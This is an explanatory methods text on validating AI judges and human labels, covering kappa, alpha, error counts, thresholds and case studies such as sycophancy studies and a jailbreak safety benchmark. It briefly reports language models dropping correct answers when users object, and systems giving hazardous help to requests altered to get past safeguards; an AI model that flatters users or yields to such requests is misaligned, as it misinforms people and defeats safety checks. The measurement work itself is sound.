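Labellers should not see the judge's verdict. Suppose a labeller working alone would disagree with the judge on 20% of replies, but switches to the judge's verdict in half of those cases after seeing it. Agreement rises from 80% to 90% although the judge is no better than before. Labellers should also work without seeing each other's labels, and the evaluator should hide the system's name, because people may expect flattery from a system known for it. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026), the second annotator saw neither the first annotator's labels nor the judge's.

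If a system endorses 5% of false claims, a random sample of 200 replies will contain only about 10 endorsements, which is too few to learn how often the judge misses one. The evaluator can label extra replies that the judge marked as endorsements, but must also label some that it did not mark, because the missed endorsements are among them. This sample no longer has the natural mix of replies, so the evaluator must record each reply's chance of selection and weight the results accordingly.

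The sample should also cover the range of systems and topics that the judge will score, because a judge that does well on blunt replies may still fail on polite ones. Alnasser and colleagues drew a stratified random sample of 320 of their 32,340 responses for human labelling, spread across AI models, tasks, subject areas and kinds of user objection.

### Three measures of agreement

The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of replies that two labellers label the same way. It can be misleading when one label is much more common than the other. In the invented results below, two labellers each read two sets of 200 replies and answered yes if a reply endorsed the false claim.

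| | Both yes | Both no | Only the first yes | Only the second yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set A | 30 | 140 | 15 | 15 |
| Set B | 85 | 85 | 15 | 15 |

The labellers agree on 170 replies in each set:

percent agreement = (both yes + both no) ÷ all replies = 170 ÷ 200 = 85%

But in set A, someone who answered no every time without reading the replies would agree with the first labeller on 155 of them, or 77.5%, so 85% agreement is less impressive there than it sounds.

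Cohen's kappa allows for this. It compares observed agreement with the agreement that would arise by chance if each labeller gave out yes and no at random, in the same proportions as before:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

In set A, each labeller answers yes to 45 of the 200 replies, or 22.5%.

chance agreement = 0.225² + 0.775² = 0.651

kappa = (0.85 − 0.651) ÷ (1 − 0.651) = 0.57

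In set B, each labeller answers yes to half of the replies.

chance agreement = 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5

kappa = (0.85 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.70

The person who always answers no would have a kappa of 0 in either set. The Brennan–Prediger kappa that Bean and colleagues used always sets chance agreement at 50% when there are two options, so it gives 0.70 for both sets.

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected if all the labels were shuffled at random. It works for any number of labellers, for sets with missing labels, and for ordered categories, where confusing 0 with 1 should count for more than confusing 0 with 0.5. Alpha is 0.57 for set A and 0.70 for set B, the same as kappa to two decimal places. Han and colleagues used three labellers per answer and reported 0.79 for both alpha and Fleiss's kappa, a relative of Cohen's kappa for more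 than two labellers.

Kappa depends on prevalence even when the labellers' skill does not change. Suppose two people each mislabel 8% of replies at random. They will agree about 85% of the time however many of the replies are endorsements, but their kappa will be about 0.71 if half are, 0.58 if 17% are, and 0.31 if 5% are.

A low kappa for a rare behaviour reflects a real difficulty, although some evaluators dismiss it as a statistical quirk. If 5% of replies endorse a false claim and each person labels 92% of replies correctly, about 62% of each person's yes labels would be mistakes, because there are so many more non-endorsements to mislabel. These labels would be a poor guide to which replies endorse a false claim.

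Kappas from sets with different prevalence are therefore not directly comparable. The same labellers will probably get a higher kappa on a sample with extra endorsements than on ordinary replies. The best remedy is to publish the four counts, so that readers can calculate how often one labeller answers yes when the other does, which is 67% of the time in set A and 85% in set B.

### Where the cut-offs come from

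Papers often describe a kappa using a scale that J. Richard Landis and Gary Koch published in 1977. As Han and colleagues reproduce it, agreement is slight up to 0.20, fair up to 0.40, moderate up to 0.60, substantial up to 0.80 and almost perfect above that. Landis and Koch called the divisions arbitrary and offered them as an aid to discussing one example. On their scale, agreement is moderate in set A and substantial in set B, although the labellers disagreed on 30 replies in each.

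Klaus Krippendorff, who worked on text and media analysis, suggested stricter limits for alpha. He advised researchers to rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.80 and to draw only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.80. He held that the limit should depend on how harmful a wrong conclusion would be, but people who cite his numbers often leave this condition out.

Sampling error is another reason not to rely on a cut-off. With 200 replies, the 95% confidence interval for kappa in set A runs from about 0.43 to 0.71. This range is compatible with moderate or substantial agreement on the first scale, and with rejection or tentative acceptance on the second.

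It is more useful to check whether the disagreements could change the decision. In set A, the endorsement rate is 15% if none of the 30 disputed replies count as endorsements and 30% if all of them do. A company that would accept any rate below 50% can go ahead without resolving them, but a company with a limit of 20% has to resolve them first.

### Consistent labels of the wrong behaviour

High agreement shows that people can apply the codebook consistently, but the codebook may still describe the wrong behaviour. If it counted any sympathetic opening as an endorsement, labellers could agree almost perfectly and still repeat the judge's mistake of treating courtesy as endorsement. Training labellers would make this worse because it teaches them to reproduce the labels in the examples.

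Alnasser and colleagues studied how language models respond when a user rejects an answer. In each conversation, a model answered a question, a scripted user challenged the answer (for example, "That's completely false"), and the model replied. A judge based on Llama 3.3 70B then labelled several features of the reply, including whether the model apologised and what it did with its original claim.

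Explicit apology was the easiest feature to label. Two human annotators agreed on it in 97% of cases, with a kappa of 0.91. Despite this agreement, an apology is weak evidence that the model changed its position. According to the judge's labels, 58.7% of the replies with an apology kept the original claim, compared with 68.1% of those without one.

Whether a model kept or dropped its claim is a much closer measure of unwarranted agreement, especially for factual questions. Alnasser and colleagues estimate that about 96% of the initial answers to those questions were correct, so a model that dropped its claim was usually dropping a right answer. This outcome was also harder to label.

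### When a judge agrees with people as well as they agree with each other

Alnasser and colleagues classified the outcome by whether the model maintained, modified, abandoned or replaced the claim. One expert annotator labelled 320 replies using the codebook that the judge's instructions were based on, and a second annotator labelled 100 of them.

| Claim outcome | Judge and first annotator, 320 replies | First and second annotators, 100 replies |
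|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement, four categories | 70.9% | 69.0% |
| Kappa, four categories | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Kappa, claim kept or dropped | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The last row merges "maintained" with "modified", and "abandoned" with "replaced". The judge and the annotators have similar results in every row. Alnasser and colleagues take this to suggest that much of the difficulty comes from the fine distinctions between categories and is not specific to the judge.

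That is plausible, but the similar kappas are weaker evidence for the judge than they appear. Both estimates are imprecise, with 95% intervals of roughly 0.44 to 0.60 for the judge and 0.41 to 0.67 for the annotators. More importantly, a judge can agree with two people as often as they agree with each other and still disagree with them on replies where they both give the same label.

Replies on which both annotators chose the same label are the best place to look for the judge's mistakes, because the right answer is least in doubt. The judge matched the annotators' shared label in only 44.9% of these cases for the four-way claim outcome, compared with 84% to 96% for the other three features in the framework. The annotators agreed on the claim outcome for 69 of the 100 replies, so the judge appears to have matched them on 31 and differed on 38. Merging the categories raises the match rate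 to 85.2%.

The 44.9% is hard to reconcile with the judge's 70.9% agreement over the whole sample. Even if the judge's labels had matched the first annotator's on all 31 disputed replies, the two would have agreed on at most 62 of these 100. The judge must then have done considerably better on the other 220, perhaps because these 100 happened to be harder for it. Whatever the explanation, readers should be cautious about the finding that models modified their claims in 18.4% of replies. Alnasser and colleagues advise more caution with the fine categories than with the distinction between keeping and dropping a claim.

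On Set A, a judge could match human agreement and still distort a score. Suppose a judge labels the same 200 replies. It gets 155 of the 170 undisputed replies right, but the other 15 are courteous corrections that it wrongly marks as endorsements, although both labellers answered no. On the 30 disputed replies, it sides with each labeller half of the time. It then agrees with each labeller on 155 + 15 = 170 replies, or 85%, as often as they agree with each other. Its kappa with each labeller is just over 0.6, higher than the 0.57 between the two labellers.

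Yet each labeller's labels give an endorsement rate of 22.5%, while the judge's give about 30%. The labellers' differences cancel out because each labelled 15 replies yes that the other did not, whereas the judge's errors on the courteous corrections all raise its rate. To detect this, the evaluator has to count errors in each direction by estimating the judge's sensitivity (the share of endorsements it labels correctly) and specificity (the share of other replies it labels correctly).

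Han and colleagues turned the comparison with people into a formal test. They first required a correlation of at least 0.80 between a judge's scores and the average human score, and 36 of the 54 models passed. They then treated each judge as a fourth labeller alongside the three people, calculated kappa for every pair, and expressed the judge's average kappa as a distance from the human average:

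z = (judge's average kappa − human average kappa) ÷ standard deviation of the human kappas

A judge counted as "human-like" if z lay between −1 and 1. 23 models met this criterion, and four more scored above 1. Kappa improves on correlation alone because it falls when a judge is consistently too harsh. But three people form only three pairs, so the standard deviation is calculated from only three numbers. The test also does not show the direction of a judge's errors.

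Han and colleagues note that a z above 1 could mean greater reliability or an oversimplified view of complex cases. Human agreement is not an upper limit for judges, because even occasional random errors can make annotators agree less with each other than with a more reliable judge. For example, if two people each mislabel a random 8% of replies, they agree with each other about 85% of the time, but a perfect judge would agree with each of them 92% of the time. When Alnasser and colleagues studied where authority was placed (with the model, an outside expert or the user), the judge's kappa with the first annotator was 0.78, compared with 0.56 between the annotators.

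Matching human agreement can still be enough for some purposes. If a bank already has staff review replies, and two reviewers agree with a kappa of 0.80, replacing one of them with a judge that does equally well may lose little, as long as its errors don't all go in the same direction. With a human kappa of 0.54, the same match may show only that the judge is about as good as another person at a task that people do inconsistently. The evaluator should then improve the codebook, merge categories that people can't distinguish, or make a more modest claim.

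### How many people should label each reply

If labellers make independent mistakes, a majority vote can correct some of them. With three people who each mislabel a random 8% of replies, the majority label is wrong about 1.8% of the time, and with five, about 0.5%. Extra labellers don't correct a mistake they all share, such as one caused by the codebook. Paying them also leaves less money for labelling more replies.

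Korn and Welty of Google Research write that the usual one to five raters per item are often insufficient, and that practitioners often need more than ten to capture the nuances of human opinion. The underlying research is *Forest vs Tree*, in which Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) fitted a simulator to existing datasets with several human labels per item and simulated two AI systems of different quality. They kept the total number of labels fixed, varied the number of raters per item, and checked how reliably a comparison would detect the difference between the systems.

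The answer depended heavily on the measure of performance. One measure was accuracy, which compares a system's label with the majority label, and another was total variation, which compares the system's whole distribution of labels with people's. For a yes-or-no label, total variation is the gap between the share of people who answer yes and the share of the system's responses that are yes. If 12 of 20 people (60%) answer yes and the system answers yes 90% of the time, the total variation is 0.3.

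The table shows results for five datasets at one setting of the difference between the systems. The first two columns of figures give the number of raters per item that produced the lowest p-value at the smallest sufficient budget. The third gives the approximate number of items that the budget for total variation would cover. The last gives the number of raters that produced the narrowest confidence interval for total variation with the same budget.

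| Dataset | Accuracy: raters | Total variation: raters | Total variation: items | Narrowest interval: raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 1 | 120 | 8 | 5 |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | 1 | 80 | 6 | 7 |
| Offensiveness across cultures | 2 | 140 | 7 | 7 |
| Job tweets, question 1 | 1 | 40 | 6 | 8 |
| Job tweets, question 3 | 100 | 240 | 1 | 1 |

For accuracy, one or two raters did best on four of the five datasets. The exception was a question with 12 possible answers. The case for more than ten raters comes mainly from measures that use the full range of opinion. Even for one of these measures, total variation, the narrowest intervals came with eight raters or fewer, so more than ten is not a general minimum.

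Another reason not to copy these settings is the small number of items. With 120 raters per item, a budget of 1,000 labels covers only about eight items. That may be enough to tell two simulated systems apart, but eight replies cannot represent everything users might say about money and medicine. Pandita and colleagues also say they have not validated the results with newly collected data, because their laboratory could not afford to.

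Other studies have mixed findings on whether to collect more ratings per item or to rate more items. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, examined seven datasets and found that, for a fixed budget, as many as 100 responses per item can give more reproducible results than fewer. By contrast, *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) reports that rating a set of documents once each gave more stable results than rating half as many twice. This comparison tested no more than two ratings per document, so it does not show whether ten or 100 would help.

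For unwarranted agreement, the number of labellers per reply should depend on the question. Whether a reply contradicts a stated fact usually has one right answer, so it makes sense to use two or three labellers per reply and sample more replies. To estimate what share of customers a reply would misinform, the evaluator needs many more readers per reply, because the variation between people is part of the result.

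### Replies with more than one reasonable label

Voting works best when each reply has one right label. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) examine tasks whose instructions allow several valid interpretations, so that a rater may find more than one label reasonable. They call this rating indeterminacy. Evaluators usually require raters to pick one label anyway, which is known as forced choice. Guerdan and colleagues propose collecting a response set instead, in which the rater marks every label that could reasonably apply.

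Forced choice hides whether annotators disagree or each find more than one label acceptable. Suppose 100 people judge whether the reply "You're right that a second strike is unlikely, but no tree is a safe shelter" endorses the user's claim, and the codebook has no rule for partial concessions. Forty answer yes and 60 answer no. They may all be sure of their answers, or they may all think that either label would do and have happened to split this way. Response sets, which let annotators select every label they find acceptable, would distinguish the two cases. Yes would appear in 40 of the 100 answers in the first case and in all 100 in the second.

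This can lead an evaluator to choose the wrong judge. Suppose 160 of 200 replies are clear and the other 40 could reasonably take either label. When people have to choose, they answer no for all 40. Judge X labels every clear reply correctly but answers yes for the 40. Judge Y answers no for the 40, as people did, but gets 20 of the clear replies wrong.

| | Agreement with forced-choice labels | Verdicts that people consider reasonable |
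|---|---|---|
| Judge X | 160 of 200 (80%) | 200 of 200 (100%) |
| Judge Y | 180 of 200 (90%) | 180 of 200 (90%) |

Judge Y does better than judge X in the usual comparison because it resolves doubtful cases the same way the human annotators do. But judge Y gave 20 verdicts that nobody would defend, while judge X gave none.

Guerdan and colleagues tested the problem on 11 real rating tasks with nine commercial language models as judges. Judges selected by the standard forced-choice method performed up to 31% worse than those selected with response sets, though the typical loss may be much smaller. The figure also depends on their own definition of a good judge, which treats uncertainty about the label as part of the data.

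Response sets do not determine which rate the evaluator should report. Judge X would report 40 more endorsements (20 percentage points) than a judge that got the clear cases right and answered no in every doubtful one, yet both judges' verdicts would be reasonable. If the doubt comes from a gap in the codebook, a ruling on partial concessions removes much of it, and people can go back to choosing one label. If reasonable people would still differ after reading the ruling, the evaluator can report the doubtful replies as a separate category.

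### When to settle a disagreement

Some researchers want evaluators to preserve disagreement between labellers. Korn and Welty criticise the common practice of keeping only the most popular label, because a reply that 11 of 20 people call toxic then looks the same as one that all 20 do. They argue that assuming a single right label is especially unreasonable for matters such as ethics, harmful intent and the character of a social interaction. A majority label can also hide the views of a minority with good reason to differ. The bank would want to know if customers new to a country regularly misread a reply that others understand, even if those customers were only a fifth of the labellers.

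The case for adjudication, where someone reviews the disputed labels and makes the final decision, is that many disagreements come from mistakes. A labeller may have missed the second sentence of a reply, or not known that the overdraft has a fee. Keeping that label as a minority opinion would treat a mistake as a considered view. A company also needs to apply one rule consistently when deciding whether a system passes.

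The two approaches suit different causes of disagreement, so the evaluator should find out why people differed. Suppose a reviewer who has not seen the judge's verdicts rereads the 30 disputed replies in set A. Twelve were disputed because an annotator made a mistake, and five of these are endorsements. Ten are partial concessions, which the codebook did not cover, and the evaluator decides to count them as endorsements. Careful readers still disagree about the remaining eight. With the 30 undisputed endorsements, the total is 30 + 5 + 10 = 45, so the rate is 22.5%, or 26.5% if the eight are also counted.

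The new rule also applies to the other 170 replies, because both labellers may have answered no to a partial concession. If there are many such replies, the evaluator should have people label a new sample with the revised codebook. Kappa should be calculated from the original, independent labels, since labellers who have discussed their differences will agree more. Publishing the original labels alongside the adjudicated ones lets readers who would have ruled differently on partial concessions recalculate the rate.

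## Count the scorer's false positives and false negatives

To find out which way a judge errs, the evaluator compares its verdict on each reply with the reference label and counts the true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives. Suppose people have labelled 400 replies from several systems for unwarranted agreement and settled their disputes, so each reply has one reference label.

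| | Judge reports an endorsement | Judge reports none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People found an endorsement | 64 true positives | 16 false negatives | 80 |
| People found none | 32 false positives | 288 true negatives | 320 |
| Total | 96 | 304 | 400 |

### Four counts and the rates they give

The table gives the judge's sensitivity, specificity, accuracy and precision. Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that match the reference labels, and precision is the share of the judge's positive verdicts that are correct.

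accuracy = (64 + 288) ÷ 400 = 88%

sensitivity = 64 ÷ 80 = 80%

specificity = 288 ÷ 320 = 90%

precision = 64 ÷ 96 = 67%

Cohen's kappa is 0.65, which is substantial agreement on Landis and Koch's scale, but a third of the replies the judge flags do not endorse anything.

Accuracy has the same weakness as percent agreement when one label is common. A program that never reports an endorsement would be 80% accurate here, and 95% accurate if only 5% of replies were endorsements. At that 5% rate, the judge, with the same sensitivity and specificity, would be 0.05 × 80% + 0.95 × 90% = 89.5% accurate. An evaluator who chose between the two by accuracy would therefore pick the program that never reports an endorsement.

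Precision, like kappa, falls as the behaviour becomes rarer. With 20 endorsements among 400 replies, the judge would catch 16 and wrongly report 38 others, for a precision of 30%.

Each rate is also estimated from only some of the replies. Sensitivity is based on just 80, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 70% to 87%. Specificity is based on 320, and its interval runs from about 86% to 93%. The evaluator has to label more endorsements to narrow the interval for sensitivity.

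Published error figures can be hard to compare because papers divide by different totals. *IndicSafe* (2026), a safety benchmark for South Asian languages, reports 33 false negatives (8.25%) and 15 false positives (3.8%), both as shares of all 400 safety judgements. If 100 of the responses were unsafe, the scoring missed 33% of them, but if 300 were, it missed 11%.

Papers also differ on what counts as a positive. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small language models as judges, uses "false positive" for accepting a wrong answer. Someone looking for bad outputs would call the same error a false negative, so readers should check each paper's definition before comparing false positive rates.

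### Samples chosen by the judge's own verdicts

The rates above assume that the 400 replies are a random sample. Evaluators often instead label equal numbers of replies that the judge did and did not report. This gives a fair estimate of precision but can greatly exaggerate sensitivity.

*Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello, 2025) checked whether YouTube videos supported the claims for which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro cited them. Three language models judged 11,943 pairs of claims and videos, and people labelled about 200 of these. The human-labelled samples contained roughly equal numbers of claims that one judge, Gemini 3 Flash, had marked as supported and unsupported. In one sample of 101 claims, this judge had flagged all 46 that a person found unsupported and wrongly flagged five others.

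The sample that gave a sensitivity of 46 out of 46 included only 50 claims that the judge had passed. Finding no mistakes among those 50 is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 6%. Suppose the judge flags 500 of 10,000 claims and is right about 450 of them. If 5.8% of the 9,500 claims it passes are unsupported, it misses about 550, and its sensitivity is only 45%. The evaluator therefore has to label many more of the claims that the judge passed, as well as weight the results.

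### What a miss and a false alarm cost

Many judges return a score between 0 and 1, and the evaluator chooses the threshold above which a reply counts as an endorsement. A lower threshold catches more endorsements but also produces more false alarms. Suppose the 400 labelled replies give these results at three thresholds. The middle threshold is the one used so far.

| Threshold | Endorsements missed | False alarms | Accuracy | Cost if a miss costs 1 | Cost if a miss costs 2 | Cost if a miss costs 5 |
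|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4 | 80 | 79% | 84 | 88 | 100 |
| Middle | 16 | 32 | 88% | 48 | 64 | 112 |
| High | 32 | 8 | 90% | 40 | 72 | 168 |

Each false alarm counts as 1 in every column. The high threshold has the best accuracy, and it has the lowest weighted error total if both errors are equally bad. If a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm, the middle threshold is best, and it stays best for any ratio between 1.5 and 4. If a miss is five times as bad, the low threshold is best.

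If the judge's scores are accurate probabilities, the evaluator can calculate the threshold directly:

threshold = cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If a false negative is four times as bad as a false positive, the threshold is 1 ÷ 5 = 0.2. Before using it, the evaluator should check on labelled replies that about 20% of those scoring near 0.2 are endorsements.

The harm from each kind of error depends on how the judge is used. If the bank's staff read every reply the judge flags, a false alarm takes them a minute, while a miss may leave a customer misinformed about overdraft fees. If a developer trains a system to avoid being flagged, false alarms about courteous corrections could make it curt. The low threshold would therefore suit the bank but could do real damage in training.

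Some misses are also worse than others. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) tests judges on records of clinical tasks into which the researchers have inserted faults. It reports separate figures for misses of the most harmful faults and for false alarms on correct records. The researchers know where they inserted each fault, so they already have the reference labels. An evaluator of unwarranted agreement could similarly take replies that correct a mistake and edit some of them to endorse it, though edited replies may be easier to judge than natural ones.

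### Errors differ between systems, languages and kinds of output

Overall error rates can hide the kind of bias that made the polite system look worse than the blunter one in an earlier example. Suppose a polite system and a blunt one each wrote 200 of the 400 replies, and 30 of the judge's 32 false positives are replies from the polite system.

| System | True endorsements | Reported endorsements | Sensitivity | Specificity |
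|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courteous | 30 of 200 (15%) | 54 of 200 (27%) | 80% | 82% |
| Plain-spoken | 50 of 200 (25%) | 42 of 200 (21%) | 80% | 99% |

The judge ranks the better system below the worse one, and the overall specificity of 90% would not reveal this. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) similarly warns that results can become biased or unstable when a judge performs unevenly across the evaluation set, and allows for separate error rates in different parts of the set.

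A scorer's error rates also depend on the subject of the output. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, tested how well AI models' safeguards prevent help with weapons and cyberattacks. The team checked its automated scorer against human labels for 600 responses. The scorer missed 11.4% of the harmful responses about cyberattacks but 33.3% of those about biology. It wrongly flagged 7.6% of the safe responses about chemistry and less than 3% in every other subject. Some groups were very small. The scorer flagged none of the 20 safe responses about biology, but with so few responses, the true rate could still be as high as 16%.

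In 60–65% of their errors, the three best small judges in *SLMJury* accepted a wrong answer. Rejections of correct answers clustered in general reasoning and in competition mathematics, where judges sometimes rejected correct solutions with unusual notation. In *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (2026), judges assigned error labels more readily than human experts and were more reliable when an error was explicit and easy to verify.

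Different judges can err in opposite directions on the same responses. *UDHRBench* (2026), a benchmark about human rights, compared several judges with human labels. One judge, Fanar, missed 14 to 20 violations for every compliant response it wrongly flagged, depending on the prompt. Adding worked examples to the prompt lowered the ratio to about five to one. Another judge produced more false alarms than misses throughout. A safety filter also blocked one judge from assessing some responses, disproportionately the bad ones. An evaluator who drops missing verdicts would overlook this, so refusals to judge need their own column in the error table.

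Comparing a judge's verdicts on translations of the same response can reveal errors without human labels. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, translated English responses into French, Arabic, Farsi, Telugu and Hindi, and asked six judges whether each version was safe. On responses that gave advice or helped with automated decisions, Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts matched across languages about 80% of the time. Unless translation changed a response's meaning, one of two opposite verdicts on it must be wrong, so a 20% mismatch between pairs of versions implies an average error rate of at least 10%.

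But consistency across languages does not establish accuracy. GPT-4o-mini's safety verdicts on the same responses matched across languages 100% of the time, apparently because it gave every response the same verdict. Command-A's matched 98.7% of the time, but Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.09. Vishnubhotla and colleagues attribute such results to one label being much more common than the other. An evaluator still needs human labels in each language to count false negatives and false positives.

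### The MLCommons benchmark as a measurement study

In October 2026 MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, published unusually detailed error figures for its own scorer in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026). The researchers measured how often eight open-weight AI systems produced hazardous content. They sent each system 264 plain requests, 24 in each of 11 hazard categories, and then versions altered to get past its safeguards. The unsafe rate rose from 11.08% for the plain requests to 18.65% for the altered ones, an average "Resilience Gap" of 7.57 percentage points.

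A group of language models scored each response from 0 to 2 on two scales. Legitimization is whether the response treats the hazardous behaviour as acceptable, and enablement is whether it gives information that materially helps someone carry it out. In nine of the categories, a response is a violation if either score is 2, but for privacy and sexual content only the enablement score counts.

To calibrate the scorer, people labelled 859 responses, which came from 15 requests, ten ways of altering them and 12 systems. Nine reviewers independently labelled the first 40, and their agreement was 0.88 on the final verdict but only 0.54 on legitimization and 0.63 on enablement. The scoring rule helps explain the difference. If one reviewer scores a response 2 for legitimization and 1 for enablement, and another does the reverse, they disagree on both scales but both call it a violation. One reviewer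 can also score a 0 where another scores a 1 without changing the verdict.

Only one reviewer labelled each of the remaining 819 responses, so the agreement of 0.88 comes from less than 5% of the set. Nobody can tell from the other labels how often a second reviewer would have disagreed. Any mistake by the single reviewer either counts as an error by the scorer or hides one.

Against these labels, the scorer passed 16.4% of hazardous responses as safe (83.6% sensitivity) and flagged 37.9% of safe responses as hazardous (62.1% specificity). Maple and colleagues chose it as the best balance among the candidates they tried and tuned it to miss few hazardous responses, which tends to raise false alarms. They say both error rates remain above their target. They also used the labelled set to choose between candidates. If they measured the chosen scorer's errors on the same responses, the figures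 are probably somewhat too favourable, because it may have been chosen partly for lucky results on that set.

The scorer's false positive rate cannot have been 37.9% on the benchmark. A scorer that flags 37.9% of safe responses, and a larger share of hazardous ones, would report an unsafe rate of at least 37.9% for any set of responses. The benchmark's unsafe rates were only 11.08% for plain requests and 18.65% for altered ones. If the scorer is at least as likely to flag a hazardous response as a safe one, it wrongly flagged at most about 11% of safe responses to plain requests and 19% of safe responses to altered requests.

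The labelled responses may have been harder to judge than those in the benchmark, which probably included many plain refusals. Whatever the reason, a reader can't apply the two error rates to the published results. Maple and colleagues advise against treating the absolute unsafe rates as precise estimates.

### Whether relative grades cancel the errors

Maple and colleagues defend the benchmark's grades by arguing that most are relative. The benchmark divides each system's unsafe rate by that of a fixed reference system. A ratio of up to 0.5 is graded "Very Good", between 0.5 and 1.5 "Good", from 1.5 to below 3 "Fair", and 3 or more "Poor". They argue that because the same scorer assesses every system, the comparison cancels part of the error common to all systems. They add that errors may not cancel evenly, because they may vary between systems, hazards and conditions.

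The argument can be tested by calculating what a scorer would report:

reported rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × false-alarm rate

The invented scorer below has a sensitivity of 84% for every system.

| Case | True rates, systems A and B | False-alarm rates, A and B | Reported rates, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same errors for both | 5% and 20% | 10% and 10% | 13.7% and 24.8% |
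| Different errors | 10% and 15% | 15% and 5% | 21.9% and 16.9% |

When the scorer's error rates are the same for both systems, it ranks them correctly but understates the difference. With A as the reference, B's true ratio is 4, which would be "Poor", but its reported ratio is 1.8, which is "Fair". False negatives alone would not change the ratio, because they shrink both rates in the same proportion. False positives add a similar amount to both rates, which pushes the ratio towards 1.

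When a scorer's error rates differ between systems, even the ranking can be wrong. For example, system B could be worse than system A but look better because the scorer wrongly flags three times as many of A's safe responses as B's. The errors cancel out in a comparison only if they are similar across systems, and even then the order is preserved but the grades may be wrong.

Relative scoring does not offset the scorer's errors at the top grade, because "Excellent" requires a reported unsafe rate of at most 0.1%. If the scorer had a false-positive rate of just 1%, a system that never produced hazardous content would have a reported unsafe rate of about 1% and miss the grade.

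The Resilience Gap similarly assumes that the scorer's error rates are the same for plain and altered requests. Suppose a system's true unsafe rate is 7% for both, but the false-alarm rate is 5% for plain requests and 12% for altered ones. The reported unsafe rates would be 10.5% and 17.0%, a gap of 6.5 points with no change in the system's safety. The published average gap may well be mostly real, but Maple and colleagues say that responses to altered requests are harder to judge. Three systems had negative gaps, and they list the scorer's failure to understand some responses as one possible explanation. To find out how much scorer error affects the gaps, they would need error rates for each system under each condition. They plan a larger set of human labels for the next version.

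### A judge that never reported the behaviour

A scorer can also fail completely on one label while its overall agreement looks respectable. In *The Missing Compliance Class*, a preprint dated November 2026, Bin Safi (2026) had eight language models classify the same responses to harmful requests as refusal, evasion, compliance or gibberish. Compliance mattered most because it meant the tested system had given the harmful help.

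The table shows the counts for five of the graders on one set of 900 responses.

| Grader | Refusal | Evasion | Compliance | Gibberish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (reference) | 644 | 121 | 128 | 7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 720 | 180 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 558 | 334 | 8 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 591 | 144 | 164 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 607 | 114 | 179 | 0 |

As a grader, Llama 3.1 8B agreed with the reference on 78.0% of the responses, yet it never labeled a response as compliance. Refusals were so common that a program answering "refusal" every time would have agreed on 71.6%. The grader's kappa was 0.451, which is low but doesn't show that one class is missing. Of the 128 responses the reference labeled as compliance, the grader labeled 96 as evasions and 32 as refusals, so a developer who relied on it would have reported that the system never complied.

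Repeating the test would not have exposed the fault. When Bin Safi ran the small graders three times and took majority votes, their compliance counts changed by at most three responses. Size does not fully explain the failure. The larger graders mostly avoided it, but gpt-oss-20b labelled slightly more responses compliant than gpt-oss-120b, which has more than five times as many parameters. The instructions associated evasion with surface features such as disclaimers, so the small graders may have failed because they relied on those features instead of checking what help a response gave.

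The reference was itself a judge, the majority verdict of three calls to Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Bin Safi does not claim is ground truth. Medical testers face the same problem when they compare a new test with an imperfect one. For such comparisons, the preferred terms in *The American Society for Microbiology collaboration with the CDC*, a methods paper on laboratory medicine, are "positive agreement" and "negative agreement". Llama's positive agreement on compliance was 0 out of 128, but its sensitivity depends on how many responses truly complied.

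Human labels suggest that the reference also missed some cases of compliance. Volunteers rated 89 of the responses without knowing the study's hypotheses. After weighting to represent all 900, their labels gave a compliance rate of 28.2%, compared with 14.9% for the reference on the same responses. The weighted sample has an effective size of only about 33 responses, so the human rate could plausibly be from about 16% to 45%. This uncertainty affects how many cases Llama missed but not its sensitivity, which is 0 under any reference that contains at least one case, because Llama never reported compliance.

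Bin Safi recommends publishing the number of responses that each grader puts in each class. This takes no extra work, and most readers who saw a zero beside 180 evasions would look at the evasions. Bin Safi also proposes a formal check for when there are several graders. It first excludes any grader that agrees with the reference less often than always giving the same answer would. It then flags any remaining grader that uses a class no more than a third as often as the second most frequent user of that class.

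On these 900 responses, the second-highest compliance count was 164, so the limit was about 55. The check flagged Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and a third small grader with 51. It applies only when at least one grader puts 10% or more of the responses in the class, so it can't help with rare behaviours. It would also pass a grader that made as many false alarms as misses, because the grader's total would be right even if many of its verdicts were wrong.

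An evaluator of unwarranted agreement faces the same risk if the codebook has a separate label for partial concessions. A judge might give that label to every plain endorsement, and the measured rate of unwarranted agreement would then be zero. The evaluator can check for this by reading a sample from each label.

### Relabelling only the disagreements

When a scorer and a human label conflict, the label may be wrong. FAR.AI's scorer initially disagreed with the human labels on 84 of 600 responses, with 74 false negatives and ten false positives. Reviewers then relabelled all 84 without seeing the scorer's verdict, the original label or the direction of the disagreement.

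| | Before relabelling | After relabelling |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses missed | 74 of 260 (28.5%) | 58 of 246 (23.6%) |
| Safe responses wrongly flagged | 10 of 340 (2.9%) | 8 of 354 (2.3%) |
| Overall agreement | 86.0% | 89.0% |

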